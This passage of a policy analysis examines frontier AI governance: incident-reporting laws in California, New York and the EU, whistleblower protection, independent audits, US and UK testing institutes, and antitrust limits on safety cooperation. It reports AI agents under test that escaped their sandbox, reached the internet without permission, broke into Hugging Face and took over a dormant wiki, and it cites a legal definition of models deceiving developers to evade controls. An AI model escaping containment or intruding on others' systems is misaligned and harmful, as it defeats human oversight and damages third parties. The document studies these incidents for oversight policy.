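Public disclosure is best for exposing false statements, because a company can't know in advance who will spot a contradiction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies should publish enough evidence for outside experts to judge whether they are following their frameworks. It accepts that incidents and new capabilities may need more careful handling. Confidential reports can include dangerous details and be filed before anyone is sure what happened, but they are useful only if the agency receiving them understands them and can act. Sharing reports among developers warns the people best able to fix the problem, and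 it helps most if developers are in the assurance game.

### What the law makes developers report

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident", including death and serious harm to health, property or infrastructure |
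| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public-safety authority in urgent cases | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

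The American definition, which Illinois also uses, is very narrow. It has four parts:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, of the kind that risk plans must cover, comes true;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

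If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition until someone was hurt. Smaller frontier developers in California must also report incidents, but the law lets the state fine only the large ones.

California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. State officials may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these versions may also be redacted. The public will have to rely on a yearly summary, first due on 1 January 2027. Because it will combine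 the incidents and omit names, rivals will learn very little from it about whether a particular developer is being careful.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, AI agents built on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The public learned of these events out of order, and of some only months later.

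| What happened | When | When the public learned of it | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission | About a month before the June alert | 26 August | OpenAI |
| A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff let the test continue | 27 June | 26 August | OpenAI |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face, which didn't know whose agents they were |
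| OpenAI traced the attack to its own models | By 21 July | 21 July | OpenAI |

The dates come from Arnold and Llerena; the California State Assembly's briefing for a hearing on the incident, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026); and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

California probably didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out three parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena find the fourth unclear, because it is hard to say whether the agents "deceived" OpenAI or whether the break-in showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. At the hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox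 and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but the statute excludes only deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing for hacking skill.

OpenAI chose to disclose a lot about the incident. It told law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED, published a technical report, and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But OpenAI gave them only six days at its offices, as Fortune (2026) notes, and let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. The public therefore has an independent account of the agents' actions but must rely on OpenAI to learn what its managers did.

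The first disclosure also prompted others. Anthropic reviewed its own security tests only after OpenAI's announcement and found three similar cases, and Meta's disclosure followed. California's law did not require any of these companies to disclose anything, and it is hard to know whether they would have looked if Hugging Face hadn't noticed the intrusion and published first.

A broader reporting duty might not have prevented the attack. If the June alert had been reportable, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, three days after the attack began. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, leaving an agency nine days to act. But the staff on call had decided that the test could continue, so they might also have decided that there was nothing to report. A rule would have to name the events that must be reported, such as any unauthorised connection to the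 internet, so that staff would not have to judge how serious they were.

The EU's wider definition may have covered the break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that future incidents may fall outside the law. One of the two models was already public, while OpenAI (2026) described the other as an internal prototype that it never meant to release. An incident involving only unreleased models would probably be harder to bring under the Act, which mainly concerns models on the European market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers contest the Act's reach.

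In October, the EU AI Office used its power to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI has also filed a formal report about a separate incident in the spring, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

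### Whistleblowers and immunity

A company that discovers an incident may gain by hiding it. Suppose reporting the incident would do the company 20 units of harm through bad publicity and legal trouble, and being caught hiding it would do 100. The company does better to report only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. Government can raise that chance by protecting employees who come forward. It can also reduce the harm from reporting by accepting confidential reports. If a confidential report does the company only 5 units of harm, it has reason to report once the chance of discovery passes 5%.

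SB 53 protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that the developer has broken the law or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting such concerns and tell the employee each month what they have done in response. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

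These protections make the ban on false statements more credible. Suppose a developer publicly says that it ran the biological-weapons study its framework requires, when it skipped the study. Outsiders have no way to know, but the scientist assigned to it does, and can safely tell the attorney general because both the skipped study and the false statement break the law. Before SB 53, skipping the study might have broken only a voluntary promise, and CSET notes that AI company employees have criticised ordinary whistleblower laws for covering only illegal conduct.

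SB 53's whistleblower protections have gaps. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that they don't cover outside evaluators, who may be the first to see a bad result. An employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they believe it could reach the catastrophic threshold. Someone who had seen agents reach the internet in May might reasonably have wondered whether that qualified.

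Aviation encourages reporting by protecting the people who report. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes their names and publishes the lessons, and has received more than two million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does regulate airlines, promises in its Advisory Circular 00-46 not to fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days and have no violation in the previous five years. The promise doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

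Frontier AI has far fewer companies than aviation has pilots, so removing a name may not hide who was involved. Pilots also have a stronger reason to be honest about danger, because they are on the plane. But the American limits on immunity would transfer quite well to AI. Under those limits, an engineer who reported the warning signs in May or June could have had protection, but OpenAI would have had none for the break-in itself.

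### Secrets, dangerous details and lawsuits

Companies object that disclosure can reveal trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The harder cases involve information that is both commercially valuable and important for safety. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a new technique for controlling a model's behaviour, which may also improve the model. Companies are much less likely to have a good reason to keep secret whether they ran a test they had promised.

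A full account of how a model helped with a weapon or broke into a system could also teach someone to repeat it. Companies should therefore share the method only with an agency and those who can fix the weakness, but they should still publish that the incident happened, how serious it was and what they did about it.

The objection about lawsuits is stronger. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), a business school's commentary on the case, Laseter warns that regulation could discourage voluntary reporting and leave everyone less informed. OpenAI conceded in its August report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in November California sued it over the incident, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. A company with a similar undisclosed incident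 might conclude from OpenAI's experience that it should say less.

Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny. This is mainly an argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, since a duty that applies to every developer reduces the disadvantage. The European Commission has also said that filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

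On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had not supported until after it became law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the earlier warnings, when agents were getting around OpenAI's own restrictions and, as far as its staff knew, had not broken into anyone else's systems.

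Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could protect established developers from smaller competitors but might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His concern applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. OpenAI says its new safeguards have taken substantial engineering and computing power and have delayed its research, whereas California's incident form requires little more than a date and a short description. A small developer could easily fill in the form, but it might not be able to afford the monitoring needed to detect an incident.

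## Evaluations and independent audits

When a developer publishes its safety results, readers depend on its account of tests that it designed and ran. Someone else can check that account by examining the model or the company. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In an independent audit, an outside party checks whether the developer does what its framework or the law says. For example, an evaluator might find that a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and an auditor might find that the company broke its promise to test for this before release.

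### Who examines whom, and on what terms

| | Evaluating a model | Auditing a company |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | Usually the developer, which invites a private tester or agrees to work with a government institute | The developer, under both the White House accord and Illinois law |
| Who pays? | The developer or donors for private testers, taxpayers for a government institute | Normally the developer |
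| What must the examiner see? | The model before release, and ideally a version without its safeguards | Test records, security controls and the staff who made the decisions |
| What is the standard? | Often none: the examiner measures, and someone else decides how much risk is too much | The company's own framework and whatever the law adds |
| Who sees the result? | The developer and the examiner, unless one of them publishes it | The company's board under the accord; Illinois law has its own rules on reporting and publication |

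The developer has a lot of influence over most of these terms, and not only through money. For example, OpenAI limited what METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face break-in. An examiner that takes no fee can still lose its access if it asks for too much.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proposal from third-party evaluators to set minimum terms for everyone in their field. The terms cover access to models, pay that depends on the result, and when an evaluator should step aside because of a conflict of interest. This is self-regulation by evaluators and, as with other self-regulation, it can be avoided, since a developer that dislikes the terms can look for an evaluator who accepts less.

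### What government can supply

Government knows things about weapons that no company does. A private tester can ask a model about steps described in textbooks, but officials who have studied real weapons programmes know which steps people failed at. They can't publish a test that names those steps, because it would help an attacker. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, lists classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing among the things no private company can replicate.

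The government's knowledge is useful only if it reaches the people doing the tests. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's proposal and points out that testers would need security clearances and agencies would need ways to share the data. She says these arrangements don't exist in usable form, and that building them may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

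Government can also give every developer the same test. The US government's testing centre, housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has drafted guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much more people can do with a model than without it. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. Shared methods would make developers' results easier to compare, but the guidance is voluntary.

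A public examiner has no products to sell or clients to keep, but it may have political interests. It will probably also hire from the companies it examines, because few other people have the skills. Khan therefore recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period for staff who move between the examiner and those companies.

### A simulation of secret tests and paid evaluators

Developers can train a model to do well on a test whose questions are public. One remedy is to keep the questions secret, which a government institute is well placed to do. Dave and colleagues examined this remedy in a simulation published in October 2026.

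The simulated market has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. In some runs, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, while in others all decisions follow fixed rules. Each developer has a true level of ability in six areas, such as coding and safety. A benchmark, or standard test, combines these abilities into one score. The researchers measure the gap between that score and how well the developer's model meets the needs of the customers who care most about the skills tested.

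In the runs with language models, switching from entirely public to entirely secret benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered following instructions, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark was mainly meant to measure knowledge, but its secret version gave more credit for general reasoning, at which the developers were stronger, so scores rose although the models had become no more useful to doctors.

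This result depends heavily on the assumption that the secret questions measure a somewhat different mix of skills from the public ones. When the researchers hid the results but kept the mix the same, the consistent pattern disappeared. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not as a prediction about any real market. It also measures customer satisfaction, which is a poor guide to whether a model could help a terrorist. But it suggests that a public institute should check what its secret questions measure as carefully as it guards them.

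Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that developers pay. Developers could buy several attempts at each benchmark and have only the best one count, and those that paid learned about new benchmarks early. The gap between scores and satisfaction grew slightly in both runs with language models. Two runs can't establish much, and their results differed from the rule-based version's on whether paid evaluation concentrates the market. The simulation also has a regulator that can order audits. The researchers sketched a study of whether audits make companies keep voluntary safety promises, but did not run it.

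A developer that buys several attempts at a safety test has a better chance of getting a dangerous model passed by mistake. If the test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time and its errors are independent, a developer that submits five slightly different versions has about a 41% chance that at least one passes. Something similar has happened with ordinary benchmarks. Dave and colleagues cite research showing that Meta privately tested 27 versions on a popular leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Evaluators should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the best result.

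### The US centre

The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in them, and helps industry write voluntary standards. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft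 and xAI let the centre test models before and after release.

The centre can't compel a company to submit a model. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers for voluntary review (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The White House finalised a framework for this testing in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't know which models it covered or what happened after a bad result.

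The centre also has very little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. This has to cover everything from testing American models to studying Chinese ones. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year. Even then, she expects the main constraint to be the cost of hiring experts whom AI companies also want, because running tests takes much less computing power than training a model.

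CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026, Collin Burns lost the director's job less than a week after taking it, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, without a public explanation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

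In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters told the Associated Press that closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding, while critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

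The critics' concern seems reasonable given what has happened to the centre's public reports. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays reports that the administration told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. Congress began asking about this in August. The halt was not complete, because NIST's website carries the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after news of the order. An institute that publishes on Chinese models but not American ones may still help officials and the developers it tests, but it does much less for a customer choosing between American models, or for an American developer that wants to know whether its rivals are being careful.

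The centre's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other countries. A finding that an American model is dangerous would make that job harder, so the centre has a reason to prefer favourable results, even though its staff have no commercial stake in them.

### The UK institute

Britain set up its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government's science department and has relied on developers to agree to pre-release tests of their models. Like its American counterpart, it began without statutory power to demand access or block a release. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave each developer an outside opinion it had not paid for.

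The Associated Press comparison implies that the British institute's budget is about $80 million a year. The institute can use it to develop tests as well as run them. It has also released Inspect, free software that lets others build and repeat evaluations. But most frontier developers are American. If one of them withdrew its cooperation, the British government could publicly ask why, but it could test the model only after it went on sale.

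### Factories that chose their own auditors

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions, but each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. They left about half under the old system and moved the rest to a new one with four changes:

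1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Other teams returned to some factories, without warning the auditors, to repeat the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

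Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, instead says that auditors chosen by the factory were 80% more likely to give a falsely rosy picture. This greatly understates the effect, because an 80% drop means the old rate was five times the new one.

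The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the old system, a modest drop relative to the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator learned their true emissions.

### Applying the experiment to AI auditors

An AI auditor would face similar incentives. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and expects to keep the client for four more years if its report is favourable. A critical report then costs it $8 million. If being caught in a false report would cost it $20 million, the firm is better off reporting honestly only if the chance of being caught is above 40%. If someone else assigns its clients each year, a critical report costs it nothing, and even a small chance of being caught is enough to make honesty the better choice.

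This problem is worse in frontier AI because auditors have so few potential clients. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so an auditor that offends one may lose a fifth of its possible market. It might also worry that the other four will prefer a more accommodating firm.

The Gujarat experiment introduced its reforms together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat checks. Random assignment would also be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, because there are only a few qualified auditors, and some may advise a rival or have poor security. A developer should be able to reject an auditor for reasons like these, but it should have to tell whoever makes the assignments why.

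Repeat checks may be easier to adopt. A developer could keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor examined, and a public institute could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on it. This would need fewer staff than auditing every company from scratch. It would work for tests with measurable results, such as how often a safeguard blocks dangerous requests, but not for an auditor's opinion that a company's safety culture is adequate.

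Gujarat's auditors also measured pollution against a limit the government had set, and the regulator could punish a factory that exceeded it. Honest reports would have been less useful if each factory had set its own limit.

### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, every developer that the state requires to write a risk plan must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year. DLA Piper (2026) calls this the main difference between the Illinois law and similar laws in California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from transparency to verification.

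Illinois bill SB 315 sets requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, retaining and publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315*. These requirements should help with a problem in the White House accord, which calls for each company to engage an auditor by the end of 2026 but has the auditor report only to the company's board. Penalties under the Illinois bill reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

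However, the developer hires the auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A law requiring independence can exclude an auditor that owns shares in the company, but the auditor will still want to be hired again next year. Illinois could address this by having a public body assign auditors or by having someone repeat a sample of their work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay until 2028 gives developers time to prepare, and the state could also use that time to prepare.

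Auditors are also in short supply. Khan wrote in June 2026 that there was no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI, or system for certifying them. An accreditation scheme could test auditors' technical skills, examine their security and withdraw the licence of any who file false reports. It would do less to reduce their dependence on clients. Gujarat's regulator certified environmental auditors before the experiment, but they still reported false readings.

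Khan questions whether a market of private auditors is needed. The usual model is FedRAMP, a federal programme in which approved private firms assess the security of cloud services that agencies want to use. Private assessors make sense there because government couldn't assess so many services itself. But she argues that government could assess the roughly five frontier developers directly, perhaps sooner and with less conflict of interest. She accepts that a mix of government and private auditors may become necessary if the number of models grows. Her argument about numbers is persuasive, but government auditors would also need to be free to publish findings that embarrass the government.

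### OpenAI's blueprint and what it depends on

OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June 2026, a month before Illinois enacted its law. It asks Congress to turn the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into a national law and then to override state laws on the same risks. It would build a much stronger version of the US centre, with permanent legal authority, more money and access to classified computing. The most important proposals for checking developers are:

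- **Annual audits.** Large developers would hire an independent party to check their compliance, including whether they follow their own frameworks.
- **Mandatory evaluations.** The centre would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. Developers would publish the findings and explain how they responded.
- **Certified assessors.** Organisations certified by the centre would regularly examine matters that a test before release might miss, such as security and the use of powerful models inside the company.
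- **Government purchasing.** Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation.

The last proposal could give developers a commercial reason to cooperate even if the centre can't stop a release. It would most affect companies that want government contracts.

Khan's main criticism is that the blueprint presents a sequence of steps as a list of duties. Many of the steps depend on things nobody has built. Audits need auditors and common standards, evaluations need agreed ways to measure dangers such as loss of control or AI systems speeding up their own development, and rules about "severe risk" need a definition of the term. If Congress overrides state laws before these exist, companies could be free of the old rules while the new ones don't yet work.

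Khan's charge that OpenAI leaves the prerequisites unstated is partly unfair, because the company writes that mandatory evaluations should begin only once the centre has enough expertise and capacity, and that Congress should override state laws with the federal framework "in place". But a framework could be in place on paper long before anyone can apply it. The criticism is strongest on audits, since OpenAI attaches no similar condition to the duty to hire an auditor every year. Congress could address much of Khan's criticism by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating.

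The deadline for evaluations creates a separate problem. OpenAI would let a developer release a model without penalty if the centre doesn't finish in time, even if the delay is due to a lack of staff. Suppose the centre can evaluate 24 models a year and developers submit 30. Six would be released without a completed evaluation, and nothing ensures that those six would be the least dangerous. A developer might also submit a model when it knows the centre is busy. OpenAI's reason for the deadline is understandable, because an underfunded agency could otherwise hold up useful products for months. Khan suggests a limited extension when the centre runs out of time, which would reduce the danger without allowing an endless delay.

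Khan also warns that developers could shape the tests even if government formally writes them. OpenAI wants the centre to develop its measurements with the companies, and they would supply some of the underlying data. The centre can't avoid this influence entirely, since developers have much of the expertise. But it can publish its methods where that is safe, ask outsiders to check them and make the final decision itself.

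### What an audit proves when the company wrote the standard

If a developer has promised to compare novices using its model with novices using only the internet, an auditor can check that the study took place, that it used the model the company released, and that managers received the real results. An honest auditor makes it much more likely that someone notices a skipped study, and a published audit could give rivals the confidence to run their own studies.

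The audit can't show that the study was good enough. If the company promised to use whatever methods it considers appropriate, an auditor may end up confirming only that the company considered its methods appropriate. Khan adds that an audit of compliance with a developer's framework doesn't test whether the developer's public report is complete or whether the developer redacted too much as trade secrets. She recommends that the developer file an unredacted copy with a regulator that can check.

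Outside audits achieve little when the standard is weak. For example, auditors certified Responsible Care's management practices, but this had no discernible effect on emissions. Gujarat's old system set a clear limit on pollution, but auditors misreported pollution levels. The Illinois law could have both problems if developers write vague frameworks and then choose lenient auditors.

Auditors could discourage vague commitments by listing every one that is too vague to check. If the public could see that an auditor was able to verify only 12 of a developer's 40 commitments, the developer would have a reason to make them clearer. This would partly offset the incentive to write vague plans to avoid fines.

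Unlike even this kind of audit, a government evaluation can show that a developer's test is too weak, because the evaluators don't have to use that test. Suppose a model passes its developer's biological-weapons test and an auditor confirms that the developer ran the test properly. If a public institute then finds that the model gives novices substantial help with such weapons, the developer has kept its promise but its test was too weak. The institute can discover this only if it has access to the model, and rivals and customers can act on the result only if the institute is free to publish it.

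## Competition law and permission to cooperate on safety

Developers that are willing to test their models for biological-weapons risks if their rivals do the same could agree that all of them will run the test. They could also agree to hold back any model that fails. Competition law makes the second agreement legally dangerous, because customers usually lose when rivals jointly decide not to sell something. How much permission developers need from government therefore depends on what they want to agree to do.

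### Agreements that are illegal in themselves

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se") and refuse to hear any justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that an agreement to stop developing and releasing products has the form of an output limit.

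Good intentions may not protect an agreement even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry couldn't defend an agreement by arguing that competition was harmful.

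Developers that agreed to slow down would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider both the likelihood and the cost of losing. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses (treble damages), and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

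Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate Section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will do the same.

The European Union's equivalent is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to limit production or technical development. If an agreement restricts competition by object, officials don't have to prove its effects, much as American courts don't require such proof for agreements that are illegal per se. But European companies can still defend such an agreement if they prove four things: it brings technical or economic progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. This leaves more room for a safety argument than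 American law does, but companies whose defense fails can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

| What developers agree to do | Example | Likely treatment in the US | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share threat information | One developer tells the others how users got past its biological safeguards | Rule of reason | Low, if they don't discuss prices or launch plans |
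| Adopt a common test | All of them run the same study of novices | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
| Refuse to release models that fail it | Each promises to hold back a model that gives novices substantial help | Unclear, possibly illegal in itself | High |
| Slow development together | All of them stop training more capable models for six months | Probably illegal in itself | Very high |

A shared test becomes legally riskier if it keeps a competitor out of the market. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the American electrical code, and they lost at the Supreme Court in 1988. AI developers could similarly exclude competitors by writing a test that only a company with their resources could pass.

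Companies can be cautious even about low-risk cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided sharing unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

The most developed plan for holding back dangerous models comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme:

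1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and very little risk. If they sign a contract with each other, a court may treat the contract as a plain limit on output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still take another company's product off the market.

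These rules are most restrictive where developers most need a binding agreement. Developers in the assurance game can exchange test results at little legal risk, but those in the prisoner's dilemma need penalties to hold them to an agreement. Felstead notes that the notification duties, verification and penalties that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that competitors had an agreement.

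### Five ways to lower the risk

| What government can do | Past use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish agency guidance | In 2014, federal agencies said that antitrust law should not block the sharing of cyber threats | It doesn't bind courts, private plaintiffs or states |
| Review a plan in advance | In 2000, the Justice Department cleared a plan for energy companies to share cybersecurity information | Reviews often take months |
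| Protect standards bodies by statute | ASTM International, which sets technical standards, registered for protection in 2004 | The statute excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Pass a narrow exemption | A 2015 law exempted the sharing of cyber threats | Companies may use it as cover for ordinary collusion |
| Require the safety measure by law | In 1971, a ban on broadcast cigarette advertising took effect | Congress has to agree on the rule |

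Guidance is the quickest of these options. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, voted against the withdrawal, and the agencies have since sought public comment on new guidelines.

A review letter gives more certainty, because the department says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. But a researcher who discovers a way around several companies' safeguards needs to warn the other companies that day. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts directly.

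The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers standards bodies and joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason, and for ventures that notify the government, it limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. This limit can change a company's decision to take part. Suppose joint safety research is worth 5 to a developer, and its lawyers see a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit over harm worth 30. The developer would stay out if it faced treble damages, which have an expected cost of 9, but would join if it faced only actual damages, which have an expected cost of 3.

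For standards work, however, the act protects the organisation that sets the standard but not the companies that take part. Felstead suggests amending the act to also allow limits on output that are temporary, open to review and respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by declaring that sharing certain threat information doesn't violate antitrust law. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer. It covers conventional cybersecurity and doesn't clearly extend to information about a model that deceives its developers or helps with a biological weapon. Congress has struggled to keep the act in force. ArcaMax reported in June 2026 that political objections had helped delay a long-term renewal.

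A public mandate avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a law isn't colluding with its competitors. In 1969, American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Congress banned the advertisements instead. A similar AI law could require every developer to hold back models above a specified level of danger. Felstead calls such legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

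### The Banks and Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, the senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrow exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- the theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by hostile countries;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
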